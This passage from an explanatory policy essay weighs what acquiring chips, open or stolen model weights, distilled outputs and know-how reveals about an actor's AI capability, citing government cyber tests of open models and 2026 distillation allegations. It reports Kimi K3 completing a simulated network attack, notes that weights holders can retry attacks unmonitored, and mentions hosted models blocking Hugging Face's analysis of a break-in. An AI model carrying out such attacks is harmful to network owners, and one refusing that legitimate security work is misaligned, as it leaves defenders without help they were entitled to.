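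A bigger difficulty is that the model may not be good enough. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws, while the best models averaged 20. In the simulated company network, a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

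The most worrying result, which the average hides, is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10% and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Someone who holds the weights can keep trying with no developer watching. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had left a route through the network open and given the model access at the start. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has directed it to and given it access.

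Renting the hardware is cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

A cloud provider can refuse customers, keep records and close accounts, so renting compute restores some of the oversight lost when model weights are published. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres relies on this. Such oversight works better against a customer who wants thousands of chips than against one who wants eight, because the smaller customer looks like any other and could buy a server instead.

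Evidence that adapting a model takes little skill goes back to 2023, when Stanford researchers turned Meta's LLaMA model into an assistant called Alpaca. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 3* puts the cost at under $600. The researchers took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for making it remained public.

Alpaca's low price makes it look like stronger evidence than it is. The researchers were experts, and part of the model's skill came from a stronger OpenAI model that generated its training examples. Fine-tuning is also much better at changing a model's behaviour than at adding new abilities. Removing refusals gives users access to knowledge and abilities already in the model, but adding a specialised skill requires suitable data and someone who can judge the results, both of which are scarce for the most dangerous skills.

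A developer can measure the worst case by fine-tuning its own model for harm and testing the result before publication. According to CFG, Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI, by contrast, announced that it would test its first open-weight language model since 2019 under its internal safety framework, then delayed the release, citing safety concerns. It released the model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. The model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's general capability index, well below the 147.3 of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released four months earlier. People who downloaded gpt-oss-120b therefore got a weaker model than OpenAI's customers already had, but without OpenAI's monitoring. Measuring how much fine-tuning could add on one dangerous subject would still require a test on that subject, because the index measures only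 general capability.

### Digital harms, physical harms and successors

The comparison with centrifuge parts mostly fails for digital harms, because the model can do much of the work itself, and the attacker can buy whatever else is needed and loses little when an attempt fails. An official can reasonably treat anyone with the weights and a server as able to do what the model does in tests, after allowing for the defenders on real networks. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The number of chips then indicates how many targets the holder could attack.

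The comparison holds up much better for physical harms. A model can give advice, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable US models did. But a novice with good advice may still fail at the practical work, as the laboratory trial mentioned earlier suggests. Model weights are therefore more worrying when a group already has a competent laboratory, and an official who learns that a group has downloaded a model should look for signs of one.

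Weights are least useful for building the next model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has GLM's weights, its training data and the engineers who work on it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that the company has delayed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips. If the report is right, even a developer with its own weights, data and staff could not make up for a shortage of compute. An outsider with only the weights would find it much harder to build a successor.

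An outsider who has a model's weights can still build on them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A derivative can outperform the original at a particular task, and its maker avoids nearly all the cost of pre-training, but matching the next frontier model takes far more than adapting an existing one.

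Model weights do not improve after someone acquires them, so they become less useful each month against defenders who keep upgrading, but they remain as useful for causing any harm that requires only a fixed level of ability.

### How far open models trail

Anyone who relies on published weights can't use closed models, the best of which have usually been more capable than the best open ones. Several groups have measured this lag as the time since closed models first matched the best open model's current performance.

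Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons to think the true lag is longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

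AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks, using 70 short problems and a smaller set of simulated networks that test longer attacks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short problems and one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did worse on the main simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag in long attacks must therefore have been more than seven months. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models in general.

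Newer estimates do not clearly show the gap closing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies an Epoch AI index for cyber skills to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and the results differ widely between two current models.

| Source | Open model | Measured on | Lag |
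|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, as reported by the National Law Review | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | General capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, as reported by the National Law Review | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
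| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General capability | 177 days |

Six months is a sensible central estimate. Defenders have good reason to plan for three or four, since being ready early usually does less harm than being ready late.

In the previous section's example, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need 2.6 years to train a model as good as the leader's. If another developer publishes a model of that quality, the small actor can have it in about six months.

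The lag between closed and open models may change. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its figures are not a forecast of when open models will match them. Controls on chips could also lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, because their developers have less access to rented chips and US companies have made their models harder to copy from. That figure is a projection, and a few weeks later Raschka put the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro at only 93 days.

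### Downloading and stealing

Download counts support the earlier example, in which a download was almost no evidence of capability. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed one billion downloads, according to the National Law Review. If people planning serious harm made 1,000 of those downloads, they would account for one in a million. The figure of 1,000 is invented and probably too high.

Ordinary users have good reasons to download model weights. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models so profitable. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

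A download that looks suspicious may be innocent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face needed an AI model to help analyse the attack. Hosted models blocked the work, so the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. An observer who saw only a firm loading a Chinese model and giving it material about a break-in could easily have mistaken Hugging Face for the attacker.

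Stealing closed weights is much rarer and harder than downloading open ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 2 of the 10 capable organisations have stolen a developer's weights, and only 1 of the other 990 has. The likelihood ratio is then 198, compared with 1.1 for a download, and an organisation known to have stolen weights has a two in three chance of being capable. However, the official learns little from the absence of a theft. Of the 997 organisations that have stolen nothing, 8 are capable, so the estimate for each falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

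The theft also gives the thief a capability it may not have had before, so the official has to raise the estimate twice, first for the skill, money and patience the operation required and then for the model itself. Tests of Kimi K3 give some idea of how large the second increase should be. CAISI and AISI switched off the outer safeguards of the closed US models they compared it with, so those models' scores are closer to what a thief would get than to what a paying customer gets. In earlier tests, the two best closed models had completed the simulated attack in six and seven of ten attempts. In July 2026, a thief would have had those models, while someone who downloaded Kimi K3 would have had a model that succeeded in one of ten.

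How the weights got out makes a great difference to what an official can infer:

| How the actor got the weights | What it needed | What an official can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded a published model | An internet connection | Almost nothing |
| Downloaded a leaked model | An internet connection and disregard for the licence | Very little more |
| Leaked weights it was allowed to have | Trusted access | Willingness to break the terms, but no special skill |
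| Broke into the developer's systems | Skilled intruders, money and time | Strong desire for the model and ability to carry out a difficult operation |

Meta let researchers apply for the LLaMA weights in February 2023, and within a week people had leaked them onto several websites in breach of the terms. Posting the weights took little skill, and downloading them took none. An insider who copies a company's weights also needs little skill, because the job already provides access. Before treating possession of closed weights as a sign of skill, an official has to find out whether the holder stole them or only obtained them later.

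Even someone who steals model weights may not be planning an attack. A rival company might steal them to avoid the cost of training its own model, and a government might steal them to study an adversary's model.

Thefts of weights are harder to discover than in the example because copying a file, unlike stealing chips, leaves nothing missing. The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. Transferring 1 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and a developer can monitor or limit transfers that large. Leading developers publicly promise rigorous security, but CFG doubts that outsiders can tell whether it would be enough.

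### What export controls can still reach

Published weights cannot be recalled, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

Closed models are one such point, since everyone who uses them goes through the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, and a month later Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions. The order was crude, but no order could have switched off GLM-5.2 for everyone once Z.ai published its weights that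 June.

Governments can also control weights before anyone publishes them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a January 2025 US rule that covered certain closed weights but exempted published ones. Under such a rule, a developer can exempt its model from the controls by publishing the weights.

Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes draft Chinese rules from October 2026 that would go further by restricting exports of some large models. The criteria include training compute of 10^26 FLOP, a size of two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size limit. Foreigners could still use such models as hosted services, where the developer keeps control. If China adopts and strictly enforces the rules, open models could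 fall considerably further behind, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, though existing copies would keep working.

An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, and that this would hurt American developers without doing much about foreign threats. Export controls also do little to stop someone from misusing a model in the country where its developer published it.

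Access to chips can still be controlled after model weights have spread. Chip controls can slow the training of successor models, as Zhipu's reported delays suggest, and limit how heavily a holder uses a model it already has. That limit would be a real obstacle to an actor that wanted to make thousands of attack attempts a day, but would hardly hinder one that needed only seven a day.

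## Training data and copied model outputs

A company that cannot get a closed model's weights can still pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them. Those answers are data, the hardest input for an official to interpret. Developers collect most training data from public websites, and the owner keeps the original when it is copied, so there may be no seller, shipment or loss to record. Data is also compact enough that the 14 trillion tokens in the earlier example, at four bytes each, would need about 56 TB, which fits on three large hard drives.

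Even an official with copies of the drives would struggle to judge how useful the data was, because that depends heavily on how it was selected. Two firms can start with the same web pages and end up with very different training sets if one is better at removing duplicates, errors and junk.

### Public text, restricted data and commissioned exercises

Nearly every developer has general text, so having it is about as weak a sign of capability as downloading an open-weight model. Specialised data, such as medical records, a company's source code or laboratory measurements, is scarcer and better indicates what the holder wants its model to do. Some biological data is scarcer still, because its holders restrict access for fear of misuse. An unexplained copy elsewhere would be fairly strong evidence of interest in a dangerous subject. But the original holder may never notice the theft, and the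 thief would still have to train a useful model on the data.

Developers also pay experts to make training material. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a grade. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a copy of PowerPoint in which a model learns to make slides and is graded with a marking scheme written by consultants and designers. For programming, a vendor may buy a company's code along with its old bugs and the engineers' fixes, then test whether the model can fix the bugs itself.

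Vendors invoice for this data, which makes it easier to trace. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers a broader category than environments, for which there is no separate estimate. According to ChinaTalk, Mercor got 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, while AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million a year from Chinese customers.

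When an official examines an invoice for a training environment, the product's name may be more useful than its price. Environments vary greatly in quality, and one with a faulty marking scheme rewards the wrong behaviour. ChinaTalk describes reports that Chinese developers buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves them the time and compute of trying out bad ones. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

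The subject of a training environment is a clue to the buyer's aim, but the clue can be ambiguous, as Iraq's aluminium tubes were. For example, a model that practises finding bugs gets better at both repairing software and breaking into it.

### How distillation works

Another model's answers usually cost much less than an expert's. In distillation, a developer collects questions, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the best answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them. As in pre-training, the student learns to predict text one token at a time, but here the text is the teacher's answers.

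The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found many examples of this practice. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

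A developer with full access to the teacher can copy more than its text. The teacher scores every possible next token, and a student can learn from all these scores rather than only from the token it produces. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Outside customers normally get only the text, so DistilBERT is a poor guide to what a rival could copy.

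Distillation distorts estimates based on compute because the official total includes the student's training but usually not the teacher's. Suppose a developer collects 30 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 60 billion tokens. The student uses 30 billion weights on each token, and the teacher uses 100 billion. The table applies the earlier formulas of six operations per weight for training and two for generating text. The two largest figures are also assumptions.

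| Compute | FLOP | In the student's official total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student on the answers | 1.1 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 1.2 × 10^22 | In the EU, but not under the revoked US order |
| Training the teacher | 10^26 | Usually not |

Training on the answers adds about 0.2% to the student's total training compute and would take the 10,000 chips in the earlier example about 45 minutes. An official who monitored only chips would see almost no change, even if the student became much better at the skills in the answers.

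Adding the teacher's 10^26 FLOP to the student's total would be just as misleading. The same teacher can be used to train many students and serve millions of customers, and no student learns everything its teacher can do.

### The allegations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three immediately replied to questions from the news site PYMNTS, according to *Anthropic Rallies Industry to Combat AI Model Theft*.

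Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, and called this the largest known distillation attack on itself. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter at length.

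That comes to 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. The accusation therefore depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts to one another and to Alibaba.

Anthropic also has its own interests. It competes with Alibaba, and in the same letter it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers that distil American models and to close loopholes in the chip controls. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic argues is fair use.

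On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies that Anthropic named in February. They say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

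The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. Large campaigns strongly suggest that the companies wanted the answers badly, but they are poor evidence of how much the answers improved the companies' models. Analysts made the same kind of mistake when they judged Libya's prospects by the equipment it had bought.

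In November, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee went further. They had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models since April, including where the models and their training data came from, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the full report, the committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

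The claim about American suppliers has more public support because ChinaTalk and Forbes also reported sales by named vendors. The claim about extracted capabilities is harder to check. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. These companies use Chinese models, so they know how well the models work but probably not how the developers trained them. The committees also relied on classified briefings, talks with leading AI developers and the September advisory. An official who has already counted the advisory and Anthropic's statements should therefore give the House report only a little more weight.

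Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. All three spoke anonymously, and the two insiders have as much reason to understate distillation's role as the US government has to exaggerate it.

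### What the queries show

The company that runs the teacher model can see how accounts behave as well as how many queries they send. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs that the agencies recommend looking for, including accounts that run day and night without the pauses of a human user, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and groups of accounts that act in coordination.

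These patterns are evidence of organised effort, but distillation is only one possible cause. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models in places where the developers do not offer it. A reseller with thousands of ordinary customers could produce much the same traffic as a developer collecting training data. A rival developer's traffic may also be ordinary use of the product. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation. Counting both uses together would overstate how much training data the company had collected.

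The content of the queries is better evidence of the developer's aim. A developer building a training set will probably ask for many variations on the same kind of problem and for the reasoning behind each answer. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering, long tasks and the ability to act with little supervision. The agencies' list for DeepSeek includes legal work, creative writing and answering questions. A company would want most of these skills in a commercial product, and none is specifically a weapons skill, although better programming can help an attacker.

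The capabilities a company tries to copy may also differ from those it gets. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic claimed the campaign was meant to help Qwen reach the advanced capabilities of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld that model from general release, so ordinary accounts would presumably have reached only its weaker models.

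The number of answers is also a poor guide to their value. The Shanghai researchers used about 5,000 answers, and Anthropic counted more than 5,000 times as many for Alibaba. The improvement is unlikely to be 5,000 times as large, since many of the later answers would repeat what the student model had already learned. Some answers may also be deliberately bad, because the agencies advise American developers to alter their responses to suspected distillers. The agencies say that distillers run quality checks to detect this.

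Small campaigns are also easy to miss. Eight accounts asking 26 questions a day each could collect 5,000 answers in under a month. Failing to detect a campaign is therefore weak evidence that a developer has not distilled another model.

### How much of the capability came from copying

The cleanest test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and compare the results. The developer could do this easily, but outsiders don't have its training data. They could run a rougher test by training an open-weight model on a similar number of the teacher's answers and measuring how much it improves.

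Even a perfect experiment would leave room to disagree about how much copying contributes, because its effects overlap with those of a developer's own work. Suppose a model scores 40% before either. Training on copied answers alone raises the score to 55%, the developer's own reinforcement learning alone raises it to 60%, and the two together raise it to 65%. The agencies could correctly say that copying adds 15 points to the original model, and the Chinese developers could correctly say that it adds only 5 once the model has had reinforcement learning.

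ChinaTalk places distillation in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers before reinforcement learning begins. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to contribute more than reinforcement learning to MiMo-V2.6, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, while reinforcement learning contributed more to Mistral Large 4, from a French developer. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers may get more from supervised fine-tuning because they distil more. But two models are very little evidence, and example answers can also come from people or from the developer's own models.

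The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was still new in mid-June, and Moonshot had Kimi K3 ready for government testing in July. If the agencies are right, the data probably arrived late in Kimi K3's training, after Moonshot had done most of the pre-training without it. Late training can still greatly affect particular skills.

Blocking the campaigns would be a further test. If American developers manage it and distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work, those companies' progress should slow soon afterwards, especially in the skills they had been copying. Any tightening of chip controls at the same time could also slow progress, so an observer would have to allow for it.

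### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 became famous for its low cost of $5.6 million. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) traces the figure to DeepSeek's technical report, which gives 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That works out at about $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 10,000 H800s would finish in under 12 days. The H800 calculates at about the same speed as the example chip, so at 40% utilisation the cluster would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, less than half the EU's threshold.

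The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation, but they do not estimate that cost. If DeepSeek bought 10 billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million, it paid $100,000, which would raise the total by less than 2%. The omission is large only if "true cost" means the cost of creating the model whose outputs were copied. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide, but DeepSeek was one of a great many users, so it would be odd to count the whole sum as a cost of V3.

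The figure may be a fair estimate of what it cost to rent the chips for V3's training. It is far too low as the cost of building a company that can train V3, because a price based on chip-hours excludes salaries and the long series of experiments behind the design. If V3 did depend on a stronger model, the figure is also a bad estimate for a developer with no such model to learn from. OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train* also reports the $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave for its reasoning model R1. R1 started from V3, so a developer without V3 could not have made it for that price.

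V3 may have depended on distillation, but this is less certain than the agencies suggest. They list twelve American models as teachers for V3 and R1, but at least eight of these, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek first released both models. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which may explain why some of the newer models are listed. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have been teachers for the original V3, whose cost is in dispute.

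The best-known evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs is that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* takes this as a sign that much of the training data came from OpenAI, and calls distillation "clearly critical" to DeepSeek's success. V3 had evidently learned from text that ChatGPT wrote, but people had posted a great deal of such text online by 2024, so DeepSeek could have collected some of it without querying OpenAI. V3's mistake is also weak evidence of how much it gained from that text.

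Two results described earlier suggest that copying was not the whole explanation. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek got far less from its compute than the most efficient companies. If copied answers had replaced a huge amount of training, DeepSeek should have looked much more efficient. This evidence is not conclusive, because the small developers may have been distilling too. R1-Zero also made its large gain in mathematics during reinforcement learning, by working on problems rather than copying a teacher's answers. Copied text in V3 may have given R1-Zero a better start, but the later gain came mostly from DeepSeek's own training.

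Outsiders can partly check DeepSeek's account of its chips. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes how a nonprofit called Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the random numbers that models start from. These numbers differ between generations of Nvidia chip. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It indicates that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. But it cannot distinguish the H800 from Hopper chips with faster links between them, and does not measure how many hours the chips ran.

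The same analysis indicates that DeepSeek trained its V4 models, released in April 2026, on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took thousands of these chips for two to three months. Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that a US official separately alleged that a DeepSeek model benefited from both Blackwell chips and distillation. If one model did benefit from both, its performance alone cannot show how much each contributed. DeepSeek could answer much of this question by training a smaller version without the copied answers and publishing the result.

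## The skill needed to build and to use AI systems

The Chinese developers accused of copying Claude had engineers who knew how to train a model on its answers. A firm without such people could buy the same chips, collect the same answers and still train a poor model. The third premise in the argument from acquisition to danger is that the actor can turn its inputs into a working system. To judge whether that is true, an official has to estimate the actor's skill, which customs records don't show.

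Building a strong model and using one to cause harm take different skills. A builder needs to know how to prepare data, keep thousands of chips working together and tell a good experiment from a bad one. An attacker needs to know about whatever they plan to make or break into. An excellent AI engineer may know nothing about viruses, for example. Someone who downloads published weights doesn't need the builder's skills, so the danger then depends on how much of the attacker's skill the model can replace.

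### What goes wrong in a training run

In a large training run, the chips exchange results at every step, so one broken chip usually stops all of them. If each chip failed once every five years (an invented figure), a cluster of 10,000 would stop about every four and a half hours. Engineers regularly save the weights so that they can restart from a recent copy. A team that takes an hour to find the broken chip and restart loses nearly a fifth of the cluster's time, while a team that takes five minutes loses about 2%. Some of the gap between 20% and 50% utilisation in the earlier hardware calculation is therefore due to how much practice the team has had.

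Other faults are harder to diagnose. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps when it should be falling. The cause may be bad data, a faulty chip or a setting that makes the weights change too much at each step. Sometimes the error falls again by itself, so engineers have to decide whether to wait or to go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the suspect data. A wrong decision can waste days of computing on every chip.

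The most expensive faults may trigger no alarm. Developers often split each layer of a model across several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. If the software that does this contains a mistake, training may continue and the model's error may keep falling, but more slowly than it should. In *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall mentions a bug of this kind that "quietly sabotages a run for days". At $2 per chip-hour, five wasted days on 10,000 chips would cost $2.4 million. To notice the bug, developers have to know how low the error should be by that stage. Teams mostly learn this by training many small models beforehand and changing one thing at a time.

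### Know-how on paper

Hugging Face hosts other people's models but also trains small models of its own, and it has tried to document the process in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook says that published research makes training look straightforward, because papers describe what worked and leave out the loss spikes and late-night debugging. Tunstall, who helped write the playbook, thinks most of the decisions that matter don't appear in the final paper.

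A second manual from the company, the Ultra-Scale Playbook, covers running many chips together. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, it took more than six months to write and draws on over 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. Readers get the results free and don't have to repeat the experiments.

These manuals are most useful for small runs. A cluster of 512 of the example chips would need about a year and a half to reach 10^25 FLOP. A fault that occurs once a week on 512 chips would occur five or six times a day on 20,000, so a team could tolerate it in the small cluster but would have to prevent it in the large one. Readers of the manuals would still have to learn how to prevent such faults at their own expense.

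Anyone can download the manuals, so having them is no more suspicious than having an open-weight model. But their existence should slightly raise an official's estimate of what every firm with chips and competent programmers can do. Hugging Face itself is a modestly equipped developer, and it claims that its SmolLM3 is the best model of its size, though at 3 billion weights the model is tiny by frontier standards.

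Experienced staff and plenty of chips don't guarantee a good model. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between the better and worse models of the same developer. A developer's staff changes too little between models to explain all of that spread. Part of it is presumably luck, and part comes from models built for special purposes. Even if officials correctly identify a skilled team, they can't be sure how good its next model will be.

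### The documents Linwei Ding took

Stolen documents can also provide know-how without the people who have it. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files about the computers Google uses to train large models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

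In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said its documents described plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he told Chinese investors he could build a world-class supercomputer.

The case is less serious in law than it first appeared. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Business Today, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand, and on 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced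 him to a year in prison less one day. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

Ding's promise to investors is evidence of ambition, as is Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges. A thief can't use the design of a Google chip unless a factory is willing to make the chip. The software for coordinating chips would be easier to use, but Google's engineers wrote it for Google's machines, so he would have to adapt it to whatever chips he could buy.

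Ding had some of the necessary know-how from four years at Google, but one engineer knows only part of how such a system works. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the term "communal knowledge" for what a team knows together but no single member fully knows. She is writing about weapons laboratories, but the idea applies at least as well to building a supercomputer. A company with twenty of Google's engineers and no stolen documents would probably be closer to a working machine than one with 2,000 pages of documents and a single engineer. Officials assessing such a theft should therefore find out who has moved to the new company as well as what files it has.

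### Agents that do the engineering

AI agents, models that operate a computer and work through long tasks by themselves, might let a buyer do without the twenty engineers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for renting chips, and full internet access, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

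The agents managed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to poor judgement. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. An AI reviewer in the experiment never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they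 should have started again.

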